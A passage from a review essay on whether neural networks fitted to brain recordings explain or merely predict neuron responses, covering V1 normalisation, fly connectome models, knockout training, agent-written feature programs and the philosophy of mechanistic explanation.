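|---|---|
| Subunit model, no normalisation | 46.6% |
| Normalisation with equal weights | 48.9% |
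| Normalisation with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer network | 52.3% |

Normalisation closes about half of the accuracy gap between the subunit model and the three-layer network. It therefore seems to be part of what the deeper network learned, though something else in V1 remains unexplained. The readable model is 2.7 points less accurate than the three-layer network.

The learned pools gave more weight to filters with similar orientations. Filters less than 45 degrees apart supplied 1.5 times as much normalising input as filters further apart, and those within 10 degrees supplied 2.3 times as much as those nearly at right angles. This pattern held across the ten best training runs. The textbook account came mostly from experiments with gratings, many in cats, which found little preference for similar orientations.

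Learning the weights improves the score by only 0.7 points over equal weights. This difference is more informative than the larger one between models with and without normalisation, because both models here include normalisation and differ only in whether the weights are learned or equal. The learned weights also varied systematically with orientation, which we would not expect if the extra parameters had merely fitted noise.

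The prediction score is a poor guide to which model behaves most like V1. In simulated experiments, about half of the model neurons with learned normalisation showed cross-orientation inhibition of at least 10%. Fewer did in the three-layer network, although it predicts responses to natural images better, and almost none did in the subunit model. Burg and colleagues recommend testing such effects separately instead of relying on a score averaged over photographs. They had no recordings of the same neurons' responses to overlapping gratings, so the correct proportion for this sample is unknown.

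Evidence from real cells comes from other laboratories and another species. In mouse V1, one class of inhibitory cell connects widely to its neighbours but most strongly inhibits those with similar preferences. Researchers who stimulated single neurons there also found that this suppressed neighbours with similar orientation preferences more strongly. Both results are consistent with the learned pools. But the equation describes the outcome of the suppression, not its mechanism. Inhibitory cells, weakening synapses or feedback could each divide a response in this way.

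### Using the wiring of the fly

A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, lets researchers identify every unit in a model before training begins. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with the wiring of the fruit fly's motion pathways. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable parameters.

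The number is so small because neurons of the same type share one time constant and one resting voltage, and each connected pair of types has one value for the strength of a single synapse. A connection with ten synapses is therefore exactly twice as strong as one with five between the same two types. Gene-expression data determine whether a connection excites or inhibits. Without the connectome, the model would have had well over a million unknown weights.

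Lappalainen and colleagues optimised the model for a task, estimating how each part of the image moves in short film clips, and did not train it on neural recordings. A small decoder reads the motion from the activity of the model's neurons at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, so the model's neurons have to make that comparison.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 studies. The median prediction across these ten was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark is known, and the single best version was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main inputs to these cells are not selective for direction.

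With the real wiring but random values for its adjustable parameters, the model still predicted preferences for light and dark accurately, but it did poorly on direction. The score of 32 out of 32 is therefore mostly evidence about the wiring and the signs of the synapses, while direction selectivity also required training on the task. Models built only from which cell types connect, without the connections between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

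This model is much better suited to reading a computation than the fitted networks in earlier sections, because a physiologist can test a claim about a T4 unit by recording from a T4 cell. The models also predict that TmY3, a little-studied cell type, detects motion by a route separate from T4 and T5, which new experiments could test.

But identifying the units does not determine how they work, since trained versions of the model that performed the task about equally well had different time constants and synaptic strengths. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and assumes that the wiring repeats perfectly across the eye. Its loss of accuracy is hard to compare with that of the compact V4 models, because the checks mostly concern tuning rather than how much of each neuron's response the model predicts.

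### Matching units to cells by silencing them

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) matched their model's units to visual neurons without using a wiring diagram. In each group of male fruit flies, they silenced one of 23 cell types in a bottleneck between the eye and the central brain, then recorded how the flies moved and sang during courtship.

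Their network takes the last 300 milliseconds of what the male saw and passes it through a vision network to 23 units, one per cell type. A second network turns these units' activity into movement and song. When training on data from flies with a silenced cell type, the researchers set the corresponding unit to zero, which they call knockout training.

The example of mixed features from the previous section shows why training on silenced flies helps. In that example, a network with activities of 3 and 4 gave an output of 10, and so did a network that used their sum and difference with other weights. If the two activities belong to real cells and the output is a behaviour, silencing the first cell changes the behaviour to 4. Setting the first mixed unit, the sum, to zero leaves only the difference of −1 with its weight of 0.5, so the output is −0.5. This doesn't match the silenced fly's behaviour,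 so training on silenced flies rules out the mixed network. The method works only for cell types whose silencing changes the behaviour, as the researchers found in simulations.

Cowley and colleagues then measured five of the cell types with calcium imaging. The network had not been trained on neural recordings, yet each unit explained about 35% of the explainable variance in its cell type's responses to simulated females. Networks with the same architecture did worse when trained without knockouts or with random units switched off. Knockout training also gave the most consistent predictions across ten starting points.

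When the researchers instead predicted each cell type from a fitted combination of all 23 units, the figure rose to about 65%, so the network contained much more information about these cells than the assigned units captured. Some of the mismatch may reflect the experiment, because the imaged flies were walking on a ball and not courting. Training also doesn't fully determine each unit's activity, because the second network can undo a distortion, such as squaring, as long as zero stays zero.

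Most of the model's units responded to changes in the female's position, size and rotation, and courtship depended on combinations of these units. These results challenge the view that each of these cell types detects one feature and drives one behaviour. However, only the bottleneck is readable. The researchers did not try to match the layers before and after it to real cells, so we cannot read from those layers how the fly computes these responses.

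### Writing the features as code

The last approach does not train the features. In the automated search described earlier, from *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, a language-model agent writes the program that computes them. The rules forbid optimisation, fitting loops and downloaded weights. An evaluator that the agent cannot change fits a linear readout from the features to each voxel and returns only the prediction scores, keeping the brain responses hidden from the agent. The agent uses the scores to revise the program and records a reason for each change. A second agent checks for rule violations.

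Most of the improvement in the visual-cortex search came in the first nine of 600 rounds, when the agent rebuilt a classical model of V1 from Gabor filters and divisive normalisation. Later additions included contour curvature, which measures how quickly the local orientation changes, and surface geometry, which treats brightness as height and classifies each location as a pit, valley, saddle, ridge or bump.

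The researchers then froze the program and tested it on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, fitting only new readouts. They compared it with seven classical models made of explicit operations.

| Features | Correlation, early visual cortex | Correlation, ventral visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Written program | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet | About the same as the program | 0.391 |

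Using readable features therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy in early visual cortex, but in ventral cortex the program explains only about two-thirds as much variance as AlexNet. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of depth, because the agent combined many one- and two-stage operations but did not build long hierarchies. The agent also did not invent new kinds of operation, so the search can reveal only computations that can be assembled from known operations.

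To check that the program was understandable, the researchers gave a 185-word summary of it to fresh sessions of a language model, which rebuilt the program. The rebuilt versions scored 0.451 on the original dataset, compared with 0.488 for the original program, so a short description contains most of what matters for prediction. The test is lenient, though, because the language model could already turn terms such as "Gabor filter" into code without having them explained.

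Readable features do not make the whole encoding model readable, because the readout can still give each voxel its own weight for each of 9,996 features. The researchers divided every prediction among the program's 14 computations and attributed 38% of the prediction in V1 to one form of surface geometry. Yet when they removed it and refitted the readout, the model lost at most 1.5% of the variance it had explained, because other computations could replace it. The 38% therefore reflects how this readout divided the prediction among the computations, and is poor evidence that V1 computes surface geometry. The evidence is stronger for averaged products of feature maps in the face area FFA, where removing them reduced the explained variance by 4.9%, compared with no reduction in V1 to V3.

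Reading the code was most clearly useful in a separate search, on fMRI from people listening to stories. The prediction score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 achieved with features from the language model GPT-2 XL. The new features turned out to encode only a word's position in the story. They captured a drift at the beginning and end of each scan that was unrelated to language. A fitted network could have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

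The researchers present their visual program as showing which explicit computations predict the responses, but not as identifying a unique mechanism in the brain. A useful test would be to run a second search that cannot use surface geometry. If that search found a program that scored as well using other operations, the recordings would give no reason to prefer either program, even if both were easy to read.

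## When does a fitted network explain rather than only predict?

Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether a fitted network can explain a neuron's response or only predict it. The sceptical argument has three steps:

1. To explain a response, a researcher has to identify the parts and operations that produce it.
2. Predicting the response accurately does not settle which parts and operations those are.
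3. A fitted network that predicts well therefore replaces one system that nobody understands with another.

Tanaka and colleagues, who build these networks, ask whether their field is "simply replacing one complex system" with another while understanding neither. They want a model of a circuit to predict accurately, but also to compute in its hidden layers what the brain's intermediate stages compute, to help researchers learn how the circuit produces surprising responses, and to suggest new experiments.

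The conclusion also requires that a network be as hard to understand as the brain, which the first two steps do not establish. A network could have the wrong mechanism and still be easy to follow, or have the right one and be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Must an explanation identify the parts?

The best-known defence of the first step is Kaplan and Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism behind it. Otherwise the model merely redescribes the phenomenon. For this mapping to hold, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

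Kaplan and Craver examine the difference-of-Gaussians model, which describes a receptive field by subtracting the light in a wide, blurred region from the light in a narrower region at its centre. If the centre contributes 10 and the wide region 4, the predicted response is 6. This prediction can be accurate even if nothing in the retina carries a signal of 10 or 4. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the subtraction explains the response only if the 10 and the 4 correspond to real signals, such as excitation from certain cells and inhibition from others.

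In a fitted retina network, matches between hidden units and interneurons are evidence for the first part of the mapping, that units correspond to cells. They provide little evidence for the second part, that units affect each other as the cells do, because a unit can respond like an amacrine cell while exciting a target that the real cell inhibits.

It is also unclear how much of a model must correspond to the brain's mechanism for the model to explain anything. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes a paper in which Kaplan requires only that at least one variable and one dependency correspond to something in the mechanism. On this account, the explanation improves as modellers add relevant detail. A single well-matched pathway would then make a whole retina network explanatory to some degree, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a network map onto the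 brain than whether the network as a whole is explanatory.

Ross argues that some explanations need no such mapping. Neurons with different ion channels can fire in qualitatively the same way, and neuroscientists study this shared behaviour with a pair of equations:

dV/dt = f(V, n),  dn/dt = g(V, n)

V stands for whatever excites the cell and n for whatever brings it back to rest. The two equations can explain why neurons with different channels behave alike, which a list of one neuron's channels would not, because the equations leave out the details that differ.

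This is a good objection to the claim that every explanation must name parts, but it gives little support to treating a single fitted network as an explanation, because nobody has shown which of the network's thousands of weights are irrelevant details. To explain a response in this way, researchers would have to find a property that every circuit producing the response must share, and then show that the circuits' other details make no difference.

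A bolder objection, more favorable to fitted networks, would use a standard that Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero set out in 2008. Ross quotes them as writing that a model is sufficient as an explanation if it describes the observations and predicts "what would have happened had circumstances been different". A good digital twin does this for any change in the stimulus, such as a brighter flash shown to a ganglion cell. But it can predict the effect of silencing a certain amacrine cell only if someone knows which units stand for that cell. Without that knowledge, the twin explains how the response depends on the stimulus but not on the circuit.

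### How closely does a network have to match?

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) accept the mapping requirement and argue that some deep networks meet it at a suitable level of abstraction. Experimenters already ignore most of what happens inside a neuron. They count spikes, average over trials, and often treat the cell as a unit that sums its inputs and applies a simple nonlinearity. A network of such units leaves out much the same details. An artificial network doesn't respond to drugs as a brain does, but Cao and Yamins think such differences may not matter if the question is how the brain handles images under normal conditions.

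They add two conditions to Kaplan and Craver's. The first is that the model must run, meaning that it produces the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This stops modellers from leaving out too much, as in a diagram with one box for each visual area, which cannot recognise a dog in a photograph.

The second condition sets a standard for resemblance. Brains of the same species differ, so researchers should map a model onto a brain in the same way that they map one brain onto another. For higher visual areas, they often assume that each neuron's response in one animal is a weighted sum of responses in the same area of another:

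nᵢ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ · mⱼ(x)

Here nᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i in the first animal to stimulus x, mⱼ(x) is the response of neuron j in the second, and the weights aⱼᵢ are the same for all stimuli.

If this is right, some of the non-uniqueness described in the previous sections is harmless. When the V4 responses of two monkeys are mixtures of each other, no single mixture is correct for the species, so a network can use a different one without being a worse model. This is a strong argument against requiring every hidden unit to match a separate cell.

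However, the same mapping can hide a difference that matters. Take the two small networks from earlier that both respond with |s| to a patch of contrast s. Network A adds relu(s) and relu(−s), while network B combines relu(s) with inhibition from relu(s + 1). For contrasts between −1 and 1,

relu(s + 1) = relu(s) − relu(−s) + 1

so we can write the units of either network as weighted sums of the other's units plus a constant. A linear mapping that allows a constant would rate each network a perfect model of the other. Yet a drug that blocks inhibition would change the response of network B and leave network A unaffected.

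Cao and Yamins address this by allowing the mapping between model and brain to be only as loose as the differences between real brains require. Retinal cells belong to types that recur in every animal, so a model of the retina should match them type by type, and networks A and B would then count as different. In V4, even two monkeys may not match that closely, so the mapping for a model could be looser.

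Their first condition is easier to meet for a fitted network than for the task-optimised networks they mainly have in mind. Recognising objects is hard, so a network that does it must have kept a good deal of relevant structure. But if the behaviour is one neuron's response, any network that predicts new responses well already meets the condition.

### Prediction and understanding as competing aims

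Accurate prediction does not determine the mechanism, as the non-uniqueness proofs in an earlier section show. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer trained on simulated orbits that predicted the planets' movements but did not learn the laws behind them. Prediction still matters because it rules out some models, such as a single linear filter for a complex cell.

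Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that researchers who model what neurons compute have to give up some understanding to gain accuracy. She takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

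An early method for reading arm movements from the motor cortex passes this test. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the predicted movement is the sum of these directions weighted by the neurons' firing rates. If a neuron that prefers rightward movement fires at 3 and one that prefers upward movement fires at 4, the predicted movement is 53 degrees above horizontal. It is clear from the rule that more firing from the second neuron would turn the movement further upward. Recurrent networks now decode movements better, but their builders cannot give a comparable rule.

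The older method also falsely assumes that preferred directions are evenly distributed. Chirimuuta thinks the method can still provide understanding, as other simplified and partly false models can.

Chirimuuta's main visual example is the retina network of McIntosh and colleagues. She treats it as a mathematical tool for approximating the function from stimulus to response, and says that such networks provide no picture of a neural circuit. Later work on related networks weakens this point. Tanaka and colleagues reduced one of these networks to three pathways, and the resulting diagram shows why slower flashes delay the burst. Chirimuuta accepts that networks may become more transparent but expects them to remain harder to understand than the older models.

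A readable model can lose little predictive accuracy, as the compact models of V4 and the normalisation model of V1 did. Chirimuuta also overstates the success of deep networks when she writes that they have solved the problem of predicting responses to natural images. One of her examples is the V1 study by Cadena and colleagues, in which the best network left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained.

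A more serious problem is that an account can be intelligible and wrong. The three-pathway account of the burst after a missing flash is easy to follow, but the strychnine experiments in mice point to a different mechanism. Chirimuuta could still say that the account provides understanding, but Kaplan and Craver would consider it at most a candidate explanation. Their stricter standard is better for predicting what a drug or a disease will do, because that depends on the mechanism's real parts.

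### Explaining through architecture and training

On another view, the explanation lies in the architecture, objective and learning rule that researchers choose before training, so perhaps nobody needs to read the trained weights. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes artificial networks as a language for stating theories about the brain, with these choices as the hypotheses. Choosing an architecture alone excludes many possibilities, since eight units that may or may not send a connection to each other unit and to themselves can be wired in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 18 quintillion.

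Doerig and colleagues borrow their standard of success from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme has core assumptions that its members do not test directly and other hypotheses that they do. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, if a network makes mistakes that people do not make, researchers should change its architecture or training before they give up on networks. The programme is worth continuing as long as it yields new predictions and experiments confirm some of them.

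This approach suits task-optimised networks. When a network with the fly's wiring learns to estimate motion and its T4 units become selective for direction, the task and the wiring together help explain why T4 cells have that property. A fitted network is trained to match recordings, which is the researcher's goal and not the animal's, so it cannot explain why neurons compute what they do. Its architecture can still express a hypothesis, but the fMRI networks of St-Yves and colleagues show that recordings may not support one architecture over another.

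Fitted networks are more useful for exploration. Höfling and colleagues' network predicted that one type of retinal cell had a colour preference nobody had described, and new recordings confirmed it. The network was valuable even though nobody had matched its hidden units to cells. But a research programme can make many such discoveries with networks whose hidden units mostly correspond to nothing in the brain, so the discoveries are not evidence that any particular unit does.

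### The microprocessor study

Researchers can record every unit of a network and switch off any of them, which should make a network easier to understand than a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such access reveals about a system whose workings are fully known. They used the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the simulation with standard methods from neuroscience.

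Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the analyses led towards this explanation.

| Analysis | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
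|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control registers | How the groups compute anything together |
| Forcing one transistor on at a time | 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games, and 186 whose loss stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game; they belong to general parts such as adders |
| Measuring tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly tuned transistors | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
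| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in the brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

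Most of these analyses found something real, but none revealed the instruction cycle or an adder. Researchers study fitted networks in closely equivalent ways when they measure the tuning of hidden units, switch units off or train probes. A hidden unit could be strongly tuned to orientation and have as little to do with computing it as those transistors have with setting a pixel's brightness. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists' enthusiasm for using their tools on artificial networks, but argues that doing so may not by itself bring understanding.

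Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain than on a microprocessor. They agree that neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel and have far more inputs. But many of the differences between a brain and a chip should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is deterministic, and it has only one type of transistor and far fewer modules than a brain.

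The experiments themselves are open to more criticism. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as necessary only if the game failed to draw its first frame with that transistor switched off. They acknowledge that switching off transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one.

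The dot detector from the V4 study supports this reply. Cowley and colleagues found its mechanism by also switching off one part at a time, but in a much smaller system and with dots that differed only in size. A narrow question and well-chosen stimuli can therefore make a small network readable, whereas complete access is not enough when researchers apply general-purpose analyses to a system doing many things at once.

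The dispute is also partly about what "understanding" means. Jonas and Kording mention one standard, which is describing a brain region accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. A perfect digital twin would meet that standard even if nobody could follow how it worked. Their own standard is knowing how a circuit's elements give rise to its computation, which such a twin would not provide.

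### Rules of inference

The microprocessor study suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the step from a result to a conclusion. Hu and colleagues propose explicit rules for this step, in neuroscience as well as in research on artificial networks. They start from the principle that every conclusion depends on how the researcher measured the system, and then set out five rules:

- Treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis. In prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.
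- Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.
- Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops zebra finches from singing normally, but after permanent damage to it they recover. The sudden loss disturbs other circuits, so its effect does not show the region's own role.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
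- Check what stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks, and reconsider the level of explanation if necessary.

An experiment on mice shows how to test whether parts of a circuit depend on each other. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of its premotor cortex are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. Researchers wanted to know whether each half can maintain its pattern alone or needs the other. When they briefly silenced one half, its pattern was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. It took both experiments to show that either half can keep the pattern going and restore it in the other. The same design would work on a fitted network, by switching off two groups of hidden units separately and then together.

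The rules would have prevented the mistake of calling a transistor a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", because if removing a transistor stops one game, that shows only that the transistor matters. They help less in deciding when there is enough evidence. Hu and colleagues set no threshold for how large an effect must be or how many networks must agree, so two researchers could follow the rules and still reach different conclusions.

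### Evidence for and against the four claims

A claim based on a fitted network needs different evidence depending on whether it is about a neuron's selectivity, the representations that lead to the neuron's response, the algorithm or the circuit.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The network predicts responses to new kinds of stimuli, and its preferred stimuli drive the real neuron harder than closely matched controls | The neuron responds just as strongly to the controls |
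| Representation | Cells earlier in the pathway respond like the hidden units to many kinds of stimuli, and more closely than they match generic filters | A thorough survey of those cells finds no match, or the match fails for new stimuli |
| Algorithm | The network predicts what happens when experimenters change the activity of the matched cells, one at a time and together | The response changes in a different way, or not at all |
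| Circuit | Anatomy shows the proposed connections, and switching off identified cells has the predicted effect at the predicted time | A necessary connection is missing or has the wrong sign |

Accurate prediction of held-out responses alone supports only the claim about selectivity, and only for stimuli like those tested. If a network trained on photographs predicts responses to other photographs, its predictions for gratings still need testing.

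Failing to find a cell that matches a hidden unit is weak evidence against a representation when the sample is small. If 2% of the cells earlier in the pathway behave like the unit, a researcher who records 50 cells at random has a 36% chance of missing every such cell. With 200 cells, the chance is about 2%. In the retina, physiologists can identify cell types, so they could record from every type instead of sampling at random.

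Silencing cells can distinguish between algorithms that no stimulus can tell apart. The textbook complex cell adds two squared filter outputs, while the alternative squares the largest output in a row of filters. Both respond with 25 when the textbook cell's filters have outputs of 3 and 4 and the alternative's largest output is 5. If an experimenter silences the cell that supplies the 3, the response should fall to 16 under the textbook algorithm but stay at 25 under the alternative, because the filter with the largest output is still active. A response that stayed at 25 would count heavily against the textbook algorithm, provided the experimenter had confirmed that the cell was silent and other cells had no time to compensate.

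Claims about circuits are the hardest to test because one intervention can affect many cells. The strychnine experiment, for instance, implicated a group of amacrine cells without identifying the type responsible. Physiologists would need to silence one type at a time and check that it connects to the ganglion cell as it does in the model. If the connection did not exist, the proposed circuit would be wrong, but the network could still correctly predict which flashes make the ganglion cell fire.
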